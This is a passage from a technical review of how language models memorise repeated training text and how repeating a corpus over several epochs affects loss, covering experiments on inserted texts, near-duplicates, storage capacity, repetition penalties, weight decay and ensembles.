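Both studies used copies that were already in the data, so they show only a correlation. The texts that people copy most often, such as licences and templates, may also be unusually easy to predict, and a model might complete them for that reason. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to choose at random which texts to repeat.

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) did this in *Hubble*, a suite of open models with 1 or 8 billion parameters trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens. They randomly assigned book passages, invented biographies, test questions and other texts to be inserted 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times in the training data, after removing 7,540 documents that already contained matching text. The insertions made up 0.08 per cent of the smaller corpus, too little to affect the models' general performance. The table gives the AUC of the loss test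 for models trained on 500 billion tokens. The last row is for a model trained without any insertions, so its departures from 0.5 are due to chance.

| Inserted text and model | 1 copy | 4 copies | 16 copies | 64 copies | 256 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book passages, 1 billion parameters | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Book passages, 8 billion parameters | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
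| Biographies, 1 billion parameters | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Biographies, 8 billion parameters | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Book passages, 8 billion parameters, nothing inserted | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

Repetition causes memorisation. The larger model memorised book passages about as well after 16 copies as the smaller one did after 64. The test detected almost no memorisation after a single copy.

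The number of copies needed to detect memorisation also depends on the test. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens had significantly lower loss on Wikipedia passages after 4 copies, but it did not reproduce more of them verbatim until there were 16. The model may also retain only part of a text. Some details in the biographies, such as email addresses, were much easier to recover than others.

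The same insertions were memorised less strongly in a corpus of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion, so a text's share of the corpus matters as well as its number of copies. Wei and colleagues also trained models with the inserted texts confined to one quarter of training. A model given the texts in the first quarter had not memorised them by the end of training, while one given them in the last quarter had memorised them better than a model given the same copies throughout. In checkpoints saved during training, memorisation rose while copies were still appearing and faded after they stopped.

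Eichin and colleagues offer an explanation for this forgetting. They studied Pythia, a family of open models with published training checkpoints, and compared memorised sequences that occur more than five times in the training data with those that occur five times or fewer. For each sequence, they simulated a training step and measured how closely the resulting adjustment matched the direction that would lower the loss on that sequence. A score of 1 means the adjustment points exactly in that direction, and 0 means it has no effect on the loss.

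Training on a sequence itself scored 0.3 to 0.4 for the frequently repeated group, about 0.25 for the rare group and about 0.18 for sequences that the model had not memorised. Training on other text scored below zero for the frequently repeated group, so it weakened these memories and more copies had to restore them. It scored about zero for the rare group, whose sequences apparently survive because little else in the training data interferes with them. The evidence is fairly thin, since it comes from 32 sequences per group and from simulated training steps rather than the original ones. But it fits the Hubble results, and it would explain why most memorised text needs repetition while some does not.

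### Copies with small changes

Counts of exact copies leave out passages that differ in a few words. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) tested whether these near-copies matter by inserting artificial 100-token sequences into books and training a 1.3-billion-parameter model further on the books. Ten exact copies gave an AUC of 0.90 and one copy gave 0.59. One original plus nine copies with 4 randomly chosen tokens replaced in each gave 0.87, and replacing 32 tokens in each still gave 0.68.

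*The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026) measures how much an altered copy of a text contributes to memorisation relative to an exact copy. It calculates this value, ρ, from the number of exact copies that would produce the same AUC as a set of altered ones. A ρ of 1 means that an altered copy contributes as much as an exact one. Across four models from different developers, ρ was 0.60 to 0.65 when 10 per cent of the tokens differed, and 0.13 to 0.19 when half did. Two copies with 10 per cent of their tokens changed therefore contributed more to memorisation than one exact copy.

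Adding one random token after every 20 had little effect, leaving ρ at 0.83, but shuffling that reversed the relative order of only 10 per cent of token pairs reduced it to about 0.53. Replacing 10 tokens with plausible alternatives gave 0.65, and replacing them with random ones still gave 0.54, so meaning made little difference. The model seems to retain mostly particular words in a particular order.

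These results complicate the earlier studies of web text. In the Pile, the corpus that Carlini and colleagues used, almost 30 per cent of duplicated sequences had at least one near-copy with no more than 4 tokens replaced. SlimPajama, a 627-billion-token corpus, still has many near-copies even though its builders removed near-duplicate documents. Shilov and colleagues took 100 sequences that each occurred about 1,000 times in SlimPajama and searched 5 per cent of the corpus for altered versions. From this sample, they estimated that the whole corpus contains about 3,000 more copies of each sequence with up to 10 per cent of its tokens edited.

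If each of those 3,000 counts as 0.6 to 0.8 of an exact copy, and their contributions simply add up, together they would equal 1,800 to 2,400 exact copies. A study that counted only the 1,000 exact copies would then understate the repetition about threefold. The error is probably smaller for ordinary text, because these sequences were chosen for being heavily copied.

### How much a model can store

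A model has a fixed number of parameters, so it can memorise only a limited amount of text. Morris and colleagues measured that limit with random strings of tokens, which contain no patterns to generalise from. A string of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048 takes 704 bits to record, because each token takes 11. If a model trained on the string gives it a probability of 2^−100, someone with the model needs only 100 bits to record it, and the model must hold the other 604.

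In models of different sizes, the total of this saving over the training set grew with the amount of data until it reached about 3.6 bits per parameter, then stopped growing. Doubling the precision of the parameters from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the additional bits stored nothing useful.

Ordinary text also contains patterns, so Morris and colleagues did not count as memorised anything that a larger reference model, trained on much more text, could predict equally well. Models memorised small training sets almost entirely. Once the training set held more information than the model could store, the model memorised less of each text and relied more on patterns that recur across texts. Loss on held-out text, which had risen as the training set approached that size, began to fall. Statisticians use the term double descent for error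 that falls, rises and then falls again.

The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter is specific to the method that produced it. According to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), earlier experiments with invented facts found about 2. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the random-data approach with small models trained on random labels and found about 0.78. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured a small set of parameters added to an existing model and trained on top of it, and found at least 2.00. The limit probably depends on what the model has to store and how long it trains, but all the estimates are roughly one bit to a few bits per parameter.

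Even at the highest estimated capacity, about 3.6 bits per parameter, a language model could memorise only a small fraction of a modern training set. At a loss of 2.5 nats (3.6 bits) per token, memorising one token of ordinary text exactly would take about one parameter. A model with 8 billion parameters could thus store at most about 8 billion tokens word for word, and only if it stored nothing else. Meta trained a model of this size on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 2,000 times as many.

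A language model can memorise only a limited amount of text, and repeated passages are more likely to be stored. Storing a passage takes the same number of bits whether it occurs once or a thousand times, but it lowers the training loss at every occurrence. Most of the corpus leaves almost no individual trace. Morris and colleagues therefore predict that, for most modern models, tests of whether a given text was in the training data will fail on the average text.

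### Texts that appear only once

Kandpal and colleagues tested whether removing duplicates removes memorisation, using two models from Lee and colleagues, one trained on the original C4 and one on C4 without its repeated passages. They generated a million samples from each and searched for copied sequences of 400 characters. Deduplication reduced the number of these sequences about twentyfold but did not eliminate them. One of their three detection methods, which compares the model's perplexity on a passage with that of another model, distinguished copied from new output almost as well for the deduplicated model as for the original.

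Kandpal and colleagues found that, among passages a model had generated, their comparison method had an AUC close to 0.5 for those with one copy in the training data. But when they set the method to wrongly flag only 0.1 per cent of new passages, it still found 10 per cent of the single-copy passages, against 60 per cent of those with many copies. Guessing would have found 0.1 per cent. A model can therefore strongly memorise a small minority of texts after one appearance, even though it does not do so for the typical text. Some of the single-copy passages may have had uncounted near-copies elsewhere in the corpus.

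Later work also suggests that deduplication does not prevent all memorisation. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) sampled 20,000 memorised sequences for each of several Pythia models trained on a deduplicated version of the Pile. In the Hubble suite, inserting a test question and its answer once into 100 billion tokens raised accuracy on three of the inserted tests. Deduplication also leaves altered copies behind. Shilov and colleagues estimated that removing every passage that shared 50 consecutive tokens with one of their sequences would still leave about 2,500 versions of it in SlimPajama, with up to 20 per cent of the tokens edited.

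The share of text that recent models reproduce is nevertheless small. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) found that a model completed 0.5 per cent of program functions almost verbatim when a reference model did not. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), which describes a European Portuguese corpus, reports that models given the first half of a document matched the rest for six words or fewer in over 99 per cent of cases. Such checks can miss the few passages that matter most. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) tested a multilingual model on the last part of its training data, where the Hubble experiments suggest that memorisation should be strongest. It found little memorisation on average, but the model's continuations of some individual documents were very close to the originals.

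## Repeating the whole corpus

A developer who has run out of new text can train on the old text again. For some languages there is little alternative. Muennighoff and colleagues estimate that filtering leaves around 100 million tokens of web text in each of Basque, Punjabi and Slovenian. Until 2023, most developers of large language models still made only one pass over their data. Some researchers advised against reuse because repeating a small part of a corpus many times had done marked damage. Repeating the whole corpus a moderate number of times, so that every text gets the same number of passes, does much less harm.

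### The effective-data formula

Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models of up to 8.7 billion parameters on subsets of C4, some for up to 1,500 epochs. They reshuffled the text every epoch and measured loss on held-out text at the end of each run. In one set of runs, they fixed the compute and model size and varied the amount of unique text. In another, they fixed the unique text at 100 million, 400 million or 1.5 billion tokens and increased the compute by using larger models or more epochs.

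An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four epochs (passes) on 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5 per cent higher than a model of the same size trained for one epoch on 178 billion. In smaller models, average scores on 19 language tasks did not differ significantly between repeated and fresh data up to about four epochs. These results are the source of the common rule that training for four epochs is nearly as good as training on fresh data.

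The rule is right about loss but slightly overstates how useful repeated text is. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a model of this size has a loss of about 2.15 after 178 billion tokens. An increase of 0.5 per cent is about 0.011, which is the effect of training on about 16 per cent less data. The repeated run therefore performed like one on roughly 150 billion fresh tokens, so on average a repeated token was nearly 80 per cent as useful as a new one.

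To predict such results, Muennighoff and colleagues replaced the number of training tokens in the Chinchilla formula with a smaller number, the effective data. They assumed that each pass over a text is worth a fixed fraction of the pass before it, because the model has already learned some of what the text contains. Adding up the passes gives approximately

$$D' = U\left[1 + R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-(R-1)/R^{*}}\right)\right]$$

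where U is the number of unique tokens, R the number of epochs and R* a fitted constant of about 15.4. For four epochs, R − 1 is 3 and the exponential is 0.82, so D' is 3.73U. The second pass is worth 0.97 of a fresh one, the third 0.91 and the fourth 0.85. Sixteen epochs are worth 10.6 fresh ones, and no number of epochs is worth more than 16.4.

The formula can't predict a rise in loss, because the effective data grows with every pass, however slowly, and more effective data always lowers the predicted loss. In the experiments, loss did rise when a model made too many passes, and the formula greatly underestimated the final loss of such runs, for example those with 44 epochs. Muennighoff and colleagues acknowledged this and left the rise out of the formula because they expected that suitable regularisation (training methods that discourage overfitting) could prevent it.

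### A penalty for each extra pass

Lovelace and colleagues modelled the rise directly. They trained models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens from FineWeb, for up to 16 epochs. They fitted the ordinary Chinchilla formula to the one-epoch runs, then used it to predict the other runs as if every repeated token were new. The difference between the measured loss and this prediction is the cost of repetition. It grew faster than the number of extra epochs, and more steeply for larger models and smaller corpora. The simplest formula they tried adds one term:

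$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(RU)^{\beta}} + P\,(R-1)\,\frac{N}{U}$$

The fitted P is 0.023, so a model with 250 million parameters trained for eight passes over 200 million tokens has a penalty of 0.023 × 7 × 1.25, or 0.20. A more flexible version, in which the penalty grows with (R − 1) to the power 1.68, N to the power 1.35 and 1/U to the power 0.85, gives about 0.135 for the same model.

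The effective-data formula accounted for 58 per cent of the variance in loss among the repeated runs, compared with 95 per cent for the one-constant penalty and 99 per cent for the flexible version. The penalty formulas also fitted Muennighoff and colleagues' published runs better than the effective-data formula did.

Correctly predicting new runs is stronger evidence for a formula than fitting finished ones. Lovelace and colleagues therefore took three combinations of unique text and compute, used each formula to find the model size and number of epochs with the lowest predicted loss, and trained those models.

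| Unique tokens | Compute (operations) | Formula used to choose | Parameters | Epochs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 5 × 10^18 | Chinchilla, repeats counted as new | 280 million | 12 | 25.31 |
| | | Effective data | 500 million | 7 | 23.91 |
| | | Penalty, flexible version | 700 million | 5 | 22.90 |
| 500 million | 1 × 10^19 | Chinchilla, repeats counted as new | 390 million | 8 | 18.95 |
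| | | Effective data | 550 million | 6 | 18.65 |
| | | Penalty, flexible version | 700 million | 5 | 18.48 |
| 500 million | 2 × 10^19 | Chinchilla, repeats counted as new | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
| | | Effective data | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
| | | Penalty, flexible version | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

The penalty formula led to the best model each time. With 500 million unique tokens, doubling the compute improved only the model chosen with the penalty formula and made the models chosen with the two older formulas worse. Each figure comes from one run, but repeat runs of two configurations changed perplexity by only 0.01 and 0.04, less than any gap in the table. The 2.2-billion-parameter model was twice as large as any model used to fit the formula, so the formula worked somewhat outside the range it was fitted on.

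The terms of the formula explain the choice in the last group. The table below gives them for the 700-million-parameter model trained for ten epochs and the 2.2-billion-parameter model trained for three.

| Term | 700 million parameters, 10 epochs | 2.2 billion parameters, 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Floor E | 1.84 | 1.84 |
| Model too small | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Too few training tokens | 0.36 | 0.59 |
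| Repetition penalty | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| Predicted loss | 3.05 | 2.91 |
| Measured loss | 3.02 | 2.88 |

Without the penalty the smaller model would have the lower predicted loss, 2.68 against 2.78, which is why the Chinchilla formula favours ten epochs.

The penalty also depends on when a researcher measures the loss. Lovelace and colleagues measured it at the end of training. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, used the lowest loss a run reached at any point, which is what a developer gets by saving the model regularly and keeping the best version. Epochs after that point waste compute but cannot raise this figure. Their overfitting term therefore depends on model size and unique text but not on the number of epochs, and even with unlimited training, a model that is too large for its corpus does worse than a smaller one. Their formula had the lowest typical error in 16 of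 18 tests of extrapolation to more compute or more data.

### Measuring the value and cost of a repeated token

Chai and Xiong estimated the value of a repeat from measured curves for fresh text rather than from a fitted formula. They trained models of five sizes, from 23 to 361 million parameters, on web text from Common Crawl, using 5 to 300 training tokens per parameter and 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 epochs.

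The second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as an epoch of fresh text at every budget. The average value of a repeated token fell with each further epoch, and fell fastest when the model had few training tokens per parameter. At 5 tokens per parameter, it dropped from about 0.9 with two epochs to zero or less with eight, while at 300 it dropped only to about 0.65.

They then measured the cost, meaning the excess loss over the compute-matched baseline (one pass over as many fresh tokens). One quantity predicted it across all sizes and budgets:

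$$z = (R-1)\,\frac{N}{U}, \qquad \text{excess loss} \approx 0.0203\; z^{1.07}$$

The penalty that Lovelace and colleagues used contains the same ratio, the number of extra epochs divided by the number of unique tokens per parameter. It is large when a model makes many passes over little text relative to its number of parameters. The loss here is in bits per byte. If a token averages four bytes, 0.01 bits per byte is about 0.03 per token in natural logarithms.

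A model with 250 million parameters, excluding embeddings, that trains for four epochs on 1 billion tokens has four unique tokens per parameter and three extra epochs, so z is 3/4. The excess loss is 0.0203 × 0.75^1.07, or about 0.015 bits per byte. Most of the losses in these experiments were around 1 bit per byte, so repetition raises this model's loss by about 1.5 per cent.

The form of the repetition penalty carries over between experiments better than its size. For the same model, the simple penalty with Lovelace and colleagues' constant adds about 0.017 to the loss per token, while Chai and Xiong's formula gives about 0.04. When Lovelace and colleagues fitted their penalty to Muennighoff and colleagues' runs, the constant fell to 0.0029, which gives 0.002. The three groups trained their models in different ways, and Chai and Xiong did not use weight decay, which reduces the penalty.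 A developer can therefore use z to compare plans but needs a few test runs to find the actual penalty.

The measured curves also confirm that effective data cannot describe heavy repetition. Any effective-data formula places the loss of a repeated run between that of one epoch over its unique tokens and that of one epoch over as many fresh tokens as the repeated run used in total. Chai and Xiong could compare 80 repeated runs with a one-epoch run on the same amount of unique text, and 21 of the repeated runs ended with a higher loss, so repetition harmed those models more than the extra training helped them.

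### The critical epoch count

Chai and Xiong define the critical epoch count as the number of epochs at which repeated tokens are worth, on average, half as much as fresh ones. It follows

$$R_c \approx 2.7\,\left(\frac{D}{N}\right)^{0.24}$$

where D is the number of training tokens, repeats included. The 250-million-parameter model above trains on 4 billion tokens, or 16 per parameter, so its critical count is 2.7 × 16^0.24, or about 5. Its four epochs are just within the limit. The measured counts were 4 to 5 epochs for up to 20 tokens per parameter, 7 to 8 at 100 tokens, and 10 to 12 at 300. They hardly depended on model size.

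The count rises with the number of tokens per parameter because the excess loss from repetition shrinks faster than the benefit of fresh text. With the number of epochs fixed, doubling the tokens per parameter halves z and so cuts the excess loss by about 52 per cent. In these experiments, the part of the loss due to limited text fell only as D to the power −0.19, so doubling D cut it by about 12 per cent.

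Muennighoff and colleagues' formula implies a much higher limit. With R* at 15.4, repeated tokens fall to half the value of fresh ones only after about 25 epochs, whatever the size of the model or corpus. Lovelace and colleagues fitted the same formula to their own runs and found an R* of 7.8, which lowers the figure to about 13 epochs. The difference comes partly from how the groups trained their models, and probably also from the formula's use of a single constant for both lightly and heavily repeated runs.

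Studies also disagree about whether repeated tokens become more or less valuable as tokens per parameter increase. Tian Qin and colleagues inferred from a fitted formula that they become less valuable. Chai and Xiong tried that method on their own runs and found no consistent trend, because small errors in the loss become large errors in the estimated amount of data. Unlike Chai and Xiong, Qin and colleagues adjusted weight decay for every run and used some very high values. Direct measurement is stronger evidence than the fitted formula, but it covers only models trained without weight decay.

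### Larger models on the same corpus and on larger ones

Some studies had found that repetition hurts larger models more, while others had found four epochs harmless even for large models. Chai and Xiong showed that the effect of model size depends on what the experimenters held constant as the model grew. They ran three further sets of experiments, and in each the trend followed from how z changes with model size.

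| Held constant | Effect of a larger model on z | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unique tokens (1 billion) | Rises in proportion to size | Best number of epochs falls from 15.3 at 127 million parameters to 3.6 at 2 billion |
| Unique tokens per parameter (2.5) | Falls slightly | Best number of epochs on web text stays between 3.7 and 4.4 from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters |
| Training tokens per parameter (20), half of them from text repeated eight times | Falls slightly | Excess loss on web text falls from 0.032 to 0.022 bits per byte between 45 million and 1.2 billion parameters |

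With a fixed corpus of 1 billion tokens and four epochs, z is 3 × 0.127 = 0.38 for the model with 127 million parameters and 3 × 2 = 6 for the model with 2 billion. The formula gives an excess loss of 0.007 bits per byte for the smaller model and about 0.14 for the larger one. If the corpus instead grows with the model to keep 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, four epochs give a z of 1.2 at every size.

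In two of the experiments, z falls slightly because Chai and Xiong count embeddings in N when they calculate z but not when they set the tokens per parameter. The vocabulary is the same size in every model, so embeddings make up about half of all parameters in the smallest model but only about 7 per cent in the 1.2-billion-parameter model.

On the fixed corpus, the larger models still reached the lowest loss if training stopped in time. The 2-billion-parameter model reached 0.96 bits per byte after four epochs, while the 127-million-parameter model reached 1.01 at its best. After 32 epochs, the larger model's loss had risen to 1.55, while the smaller model's was 1.02. Models with 59 million parameters or fewer showed no clear rise even after 64 epochs. A second epoch kept at least 93 per cent of its value at all four sizes where Chai and Xiong could measure it, but the average value of repeated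 tokens over four epochs fell from 0.81 at 59 million parameters to 0.59 at 1 billion.

Across the five models whose loss turned upward, the best number of epochs was about 4.5 times the square root of the number of unique tokens per parameter. Quadrupling the corpus for a given model therefore doubles the number of useful epochs. The best number of epochs for a small model applies to a larger one only if the corpus grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

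Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, had already reached a similar conclusion about corpus size from theory. They defined the effective reuse rate as how many times larger a data set would have to be for one pass over it to match several passes over the original. They calculated this rate exactly for a much simpler problem than language modelling, linear regression, in which a program learns to predict a number as a weighted sum of inputs.

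In that setting, error comes from incomplete learning and from random noise in the examples. More passes reduce the first kind of error but not the second, which shrinks only as the number of examples, n, grows. With a constant learning rate (the size of each adjustment), a single pass leaves an error proportional to log n divided by n, while the error from noise is proportional to 1/n. Repetition can therefore reduce the error by at most a factor proportional to log n. While the number of epochs is well below log n, each repeated pass helps almost as much as a pass over new examples. Once it is far above log n, further passes add almost nothing. The number of useful epochs therefore grows with the size of the data set, but only logarithmically.

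The logarithm depends on the learning rate staying constant. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, and Yan and colleagues calculated that the reuse rate then has an upper limit that does not grow with the data. The theory therefore does not establish the effect for ordinary training.

They also tested it on a real language model with about 300 million parameters. They trained it with a constant learning rate for 100 epochs on 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 1 or 2 billion tokens and compared these runs with one pass over 200 billion fresh tokens. For each corpus, they found the number of epochs at which the effective reuse rate had dropped to three quarters of the number of passes. This number was about 0.80 log n + 5.21, with n in billions of tokens. If the logarithm is natural, that gives 3.9 epochs for the smallest corpus and 5.8 for the largest. The line fits well, but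 it is based on only five corpora and one model size. With the model size fixed, a larger corpus also meant more unique tokens per parameter, so Chai and Xiong's z would predict the same trend.

### The order and source of the repeats

The loss depends on the order of the repeated text as well as the number of passes. Chai and Xiong trained models of 59 to 511 million parameters on the same 1 billion tokens in three different orders. In the usual order, a model trains on the whole corpus and then starts again. Shuffling the blocks of text differently in each epoch changed the loss by less than 0.01 bits per byte. Training on each block several times in a row before moving on raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, far more than repetition raised it in most of the other runs.

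Repeats need other text between them to produce a large difference in loss between seen and unseen text. A likely reason is that, when copies come in immediate succession, no other text offsets their combined effect on the parameters. The model then never returns to the block. With 511 million parameters and eight repeats, placing the copies back to back cut the difference from 0.10 to 0.005 bits per byte, although held-out loss rose.

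The effect of repetition also depends on the kind of text. Chai and Xiong trained a 59-million-parameter model separately on 200 million tokens from each of seven sources, including books, web pages, scientific papers and program code. All seven models improved for four or eight epochs. After 16 epochs, the loss on code was 0.16 bits per byte above its lowest point, while the loss on books had not risen. The loss rose more for sources with low entropy, where a small set of tokens makes up much of the text. Seven sources are few, but the correlation of −0.89 between entropy and the rise in loss would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

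The results were similar when the corpus grew with the model. Twelve epochs of web text were still better than one at every size, but twelve epochs of code were worse than one by 0.16 to 0.25 bits per byte. Code has more predictable patterns, so a model may learn what it can from them sooner and spend later passes learning the peculiarities of individual files. Differences within web prose seem to matter much less. When Lovelace and colleagues repeated their whole study on FineWeb-Edu, the fitted penalty changed by 5 per cent.

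### Spending more compute on a fixed corpus

A team with a fixed corpus and a growing compute budget can train a larger model, train for more epochs, or do both. Muennighoff and colleagues advised doing both but increasing epochs slightly faster than model size. In their largest test, with 25 billion unique tokens, a model 27 per cent smaller than the size given by the Chinchilla formula reached a lower loss with the same compute.

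Lovelace and colleagues instead advise training a larger model for fewer epochs once compute passes a certain amount. They traced the disagreement to the constants in the Chinchilla formula, which Muennighoff and colleagues had taken from DeepMind's data rather than fitting them to their own one-epoch runs. DeepMind's constants explained only 71 per cent of the variance in those runs, while constants fitted to the runs explained 99 per cent.

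The poor constants mattered because the effective-data formula also discounts parameters, on the assumption that a model much larger than its corpus requires gains little from the excess. With better constants, the fitted discount was almost zero and the formula favoured larger models. The discount had mostly been compensating for the poor constants. The test with 25 billion tokens is therefore weak evidence for small models, since it only showed that one model was better than the model suggested by a formula with unsuitable constants.

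Chai and Xiong's recommendation falls between the two. According to their fit, a team should increase model size and epochs together, each roughly as the square root of compute, and keep 16 to 24 training tokens per parameter. With 500 million unique tokens, the predicted loss is lowest at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs. With 1 billion unique tokens, it is lowest at 297 million parameters and 5.6 epochs. Both epoch counts are close to the critical count. Beyond these points, more compute raises the predicted loss however the team divides it between model size and epochs, as long as the model stays within the range of the experiments.

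The reason lies in the algebra of z. Compute is 6NRU, so z can be rewritten as

$$z = \frac{C}{6U^{2}} \cdot \frac{R-1}{R}$$

For a given corpus and compute budget, the first factor is fixed, and the second changes only from 0.8 at five epochs to 0.9 at ten. The penalty for repetition is then nearly the same whether the compute goes to parameters or to epochs, so the best split depends mainly on the ordinary trade-off between model size and amount of text. In the flexible penalty that Lovelace and colleagues used, the exponent on extra epochs (1.68) is larger than the exponent on model size (1.35). Replacing epochs with parameters therefore lowers the penalty, and the reduction grows as the penalty comes to dominate the loss.

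The two groups also studied different ranges. Chai and Xiong's calculation covers only runs with at least 5 training tokens per parameter, while the models that Lovelace and colleagues chose with their formula in the first table had between 0.7 and 3.6. Chai and Xiong expect any gains beyond their limit to come from models in that lower range. Their experiments on a fixed 1 billion tokens, which included models of up to 2 billion parameters, suggest the same. There the best model size grew as compute to the power 0.70, so the number of epochs grew only as compute to the power 0.30, though this estimate rests on six data points. A team can therefore follow both groups' advice by raising model size and epochs together up to about the critical epoch count, then favouring a larger model and reducing the epochs.

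Even a larger model helps only up to a point. With 250 million unique tokens and 5 × 10^18 operations, Lovelace and colleagues chose 700 million parameters and five epochs, which gave a perplexity of 22.91 in a repeat run. With twice the compute, they chose 3 billion parameters and two epochs, and perplexity rose slightly to 23.13. With 500 million unique tokens, perplexity rose from 17.73 at 2 × 10^19 operations to 18.16 at 3 × 10^19. Chai and Xiong place the limit for 500 million tokens at 2.6 × 10^18 operations, about an eighth of 2 × 10^19. Their limit is probably lower because they excluded very large models and used no weight decay.

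Below the limit, the exact division matters little. Chai and Xiong calculated that a team would lose at most 0.002 bits per byte by treating repeated tokens as fresh when choosing its model.

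## Training methods that reduce the cost of repetition

Research groups disagree about how much repeating text hurts performance, partly because they train their models differently. A developer who has to repeat text can therefore change how the model trains as well as the number of epochs. Most of the methods that help either use more compute or raise the loss on text that the model sees only once.

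### Weight decay

Weight decay shrinks every parameter by a small fraction at each training step, regardless of the text. The fraction is the learning rate times the weight-decay setting, which developers commonly leave at 0.1. At a learning rate of 0.001, a change to a parameter takes about 6,900 steps to fade by half if further training doesn't renew it. With weight decay at 3.2, it takes about 220. Training keeps renewing patterns that many passages share, such as grammar, but it renews details unique to one passage only once per epoch. Strong weight decay can erase much of the model's memory of those details before the passage appears again.

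Lovelace and colleagues trained their whole grid of models at two settings, 0.1 and 1.0. The stronger setting cut the constant in their simple penalty by about 70 per cent. For a model with 250 million parameters and eight passes over 200 million tokens, this would reduce the penalty from 0.20 to about 0.06. But for models that made a single pass, the stronger setting gave a higher loss at every compute budget, presumably because it also weakens useful patterns.

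Strong weight decay should therefore help only when a team has a lot of compute relative to the size of its corpus. The fitted formula's crossover was at about 3 × 10^18 operations for 250 million unique tokens and 1 × 10^19 for 500 million. Lovelace and colleagues tested this by using the formula to choose a model for each setting and then training it.

| Unique tokens | Compute (operations) | Weight decay 0.1: model and epochs | Perplexity | Weight decay 1.0: model and epochs | Perplexity |
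|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 3 × 10^18 | 350 million, 6 | 23.38 | 350 million, 6 | 22.93 |
| 250 million | 5 × 10^18 | 700 million, 5 | 22.91 | 550 million, 6 | 21.66 |
| 250 million | 1 × 10^19 | 3 billion, 2 | 23.13 | 1 billion, 6 | 20.34 |
| 500 million | 1 × 10^19 | 700 million, 5 | 18.52 | 830 million, 4 | 18.75 |
| 500 million | 3 × 10^19 | 5 billion, 2 | 18.16 | 2.5 billion, 4 | 16.63 |

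The two decay settings gave similar results near the predicted crossover, and the gap widened beyond it. With strong decay, the formula keeps four to six epochs instead of cutting them to two, and perplexity keeps falling as compute grows. Runs with decay set to 0.5 and 3.0 followed the same trend, so the best setting rises as the compute budget grows and text becomes scarcer.

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, a Stanford group trained models on 200 million tokens, tuning weight decay, learning rate and number of epochs together for each model size. With standard weight decay, a model with 1.4 billion parameters had done worse than one with 600 million. After tuning, loss fell steadily as models got larger. The best weight decay was 0.8 for 150 million parameters and 3.2, about 30 times the usual value, for 600 million or more. The standard recipe would have needed 2.09 times as much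 text to match the tuned model with 1.4 billion parameters.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, ran a similar search with several corpus sizes. All their models also used dropout, which switches off a random share of a model's internal units at each training step. The table gives the best settings for their smallest and largest corpora.

| Parameters | 100 million unique tokens: epochs | Weight decay | 400 million unique tokens: epochs | Weight decay |
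|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 million | 32 | 0.4 | 64 | 0.1 |
| 140 million | 32 | 0.8 | 64 | 0.2 |
| 257 million | 16 | 1.6 | 32 | 0.4 |
| 664 million | 16 | 1.6 | 32 | 0.8 |
| 1.4 billion | 16 | 3.2 | 32 | 0.8 |

The values are approximate, because the search moved in steps of two. Larger models still need fewer epochs with weight decay, but the counts are much higher than without it. For a model with 257 million parameters trained on 400 million unique tokens, Chai and Xiong's rule gives a best number of epochs of about 6, whereas Xu and colleagues found 32. Much of the apparent limit on useful epochs comes from the training recipe.

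All these experiments were small by current standards and used models in which every token passes through all the parameters. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many parallel sub-networks, overfit more to repeated data.

### Averaging several models

Two models trained on the same corpus, but from different random starting points and with the text in a different order, learn mostly the same general patterns but make some different errors. An ensemble averages the models' predictions, which partly cancels the errors specific to each model. The Stanford group averaged the models' log probabilities for each possible next token, then rescaled the result so that the probabilities added up to 1.

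An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models had a lower loss than 3.43, the group's estimate for a single tuned model of unlimited size. The best ensembles used members that had trained for more epochs with less weight decay than the best single model. Each member overfitted more, but averaging reduced the harm enough to make this worthwhile. The standard recipe would have needed 3.75 times as much text to match an ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models. The group's headline figure of 5.17 times is less certain because it is extrapolated to an unlimited number of models of unlimited size.

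Ensembles also help when compared with single models at equal compute, measured as parameters times training tokens. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026) made this comparison with wider or deeper single models. Ensembling reduced the rise in loss late in training, delayed the best stopping point and could outperform the single model.

An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute to run as one of its members. The Stanford group avoided this extra compute by distillation, which trains one model to imitate others. They generated text with eight models of 300 million parameters each, mixed it with the original 200 million tokens and trained a new model of the same size on the mixture. The new model reached a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best model of that size trained without distillation. Mixing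 the original text with text generated by a single model also improved the new model.

Artificial data unrelated to the corpus is less useful. In *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) used part of a fixed compute budget to train on synthetic sequences, such as nested brackets, before training on 100 million tokens of web text. Using the whole budget for repeated epochs of the web text gave a lower loss than any of these warm-ups.

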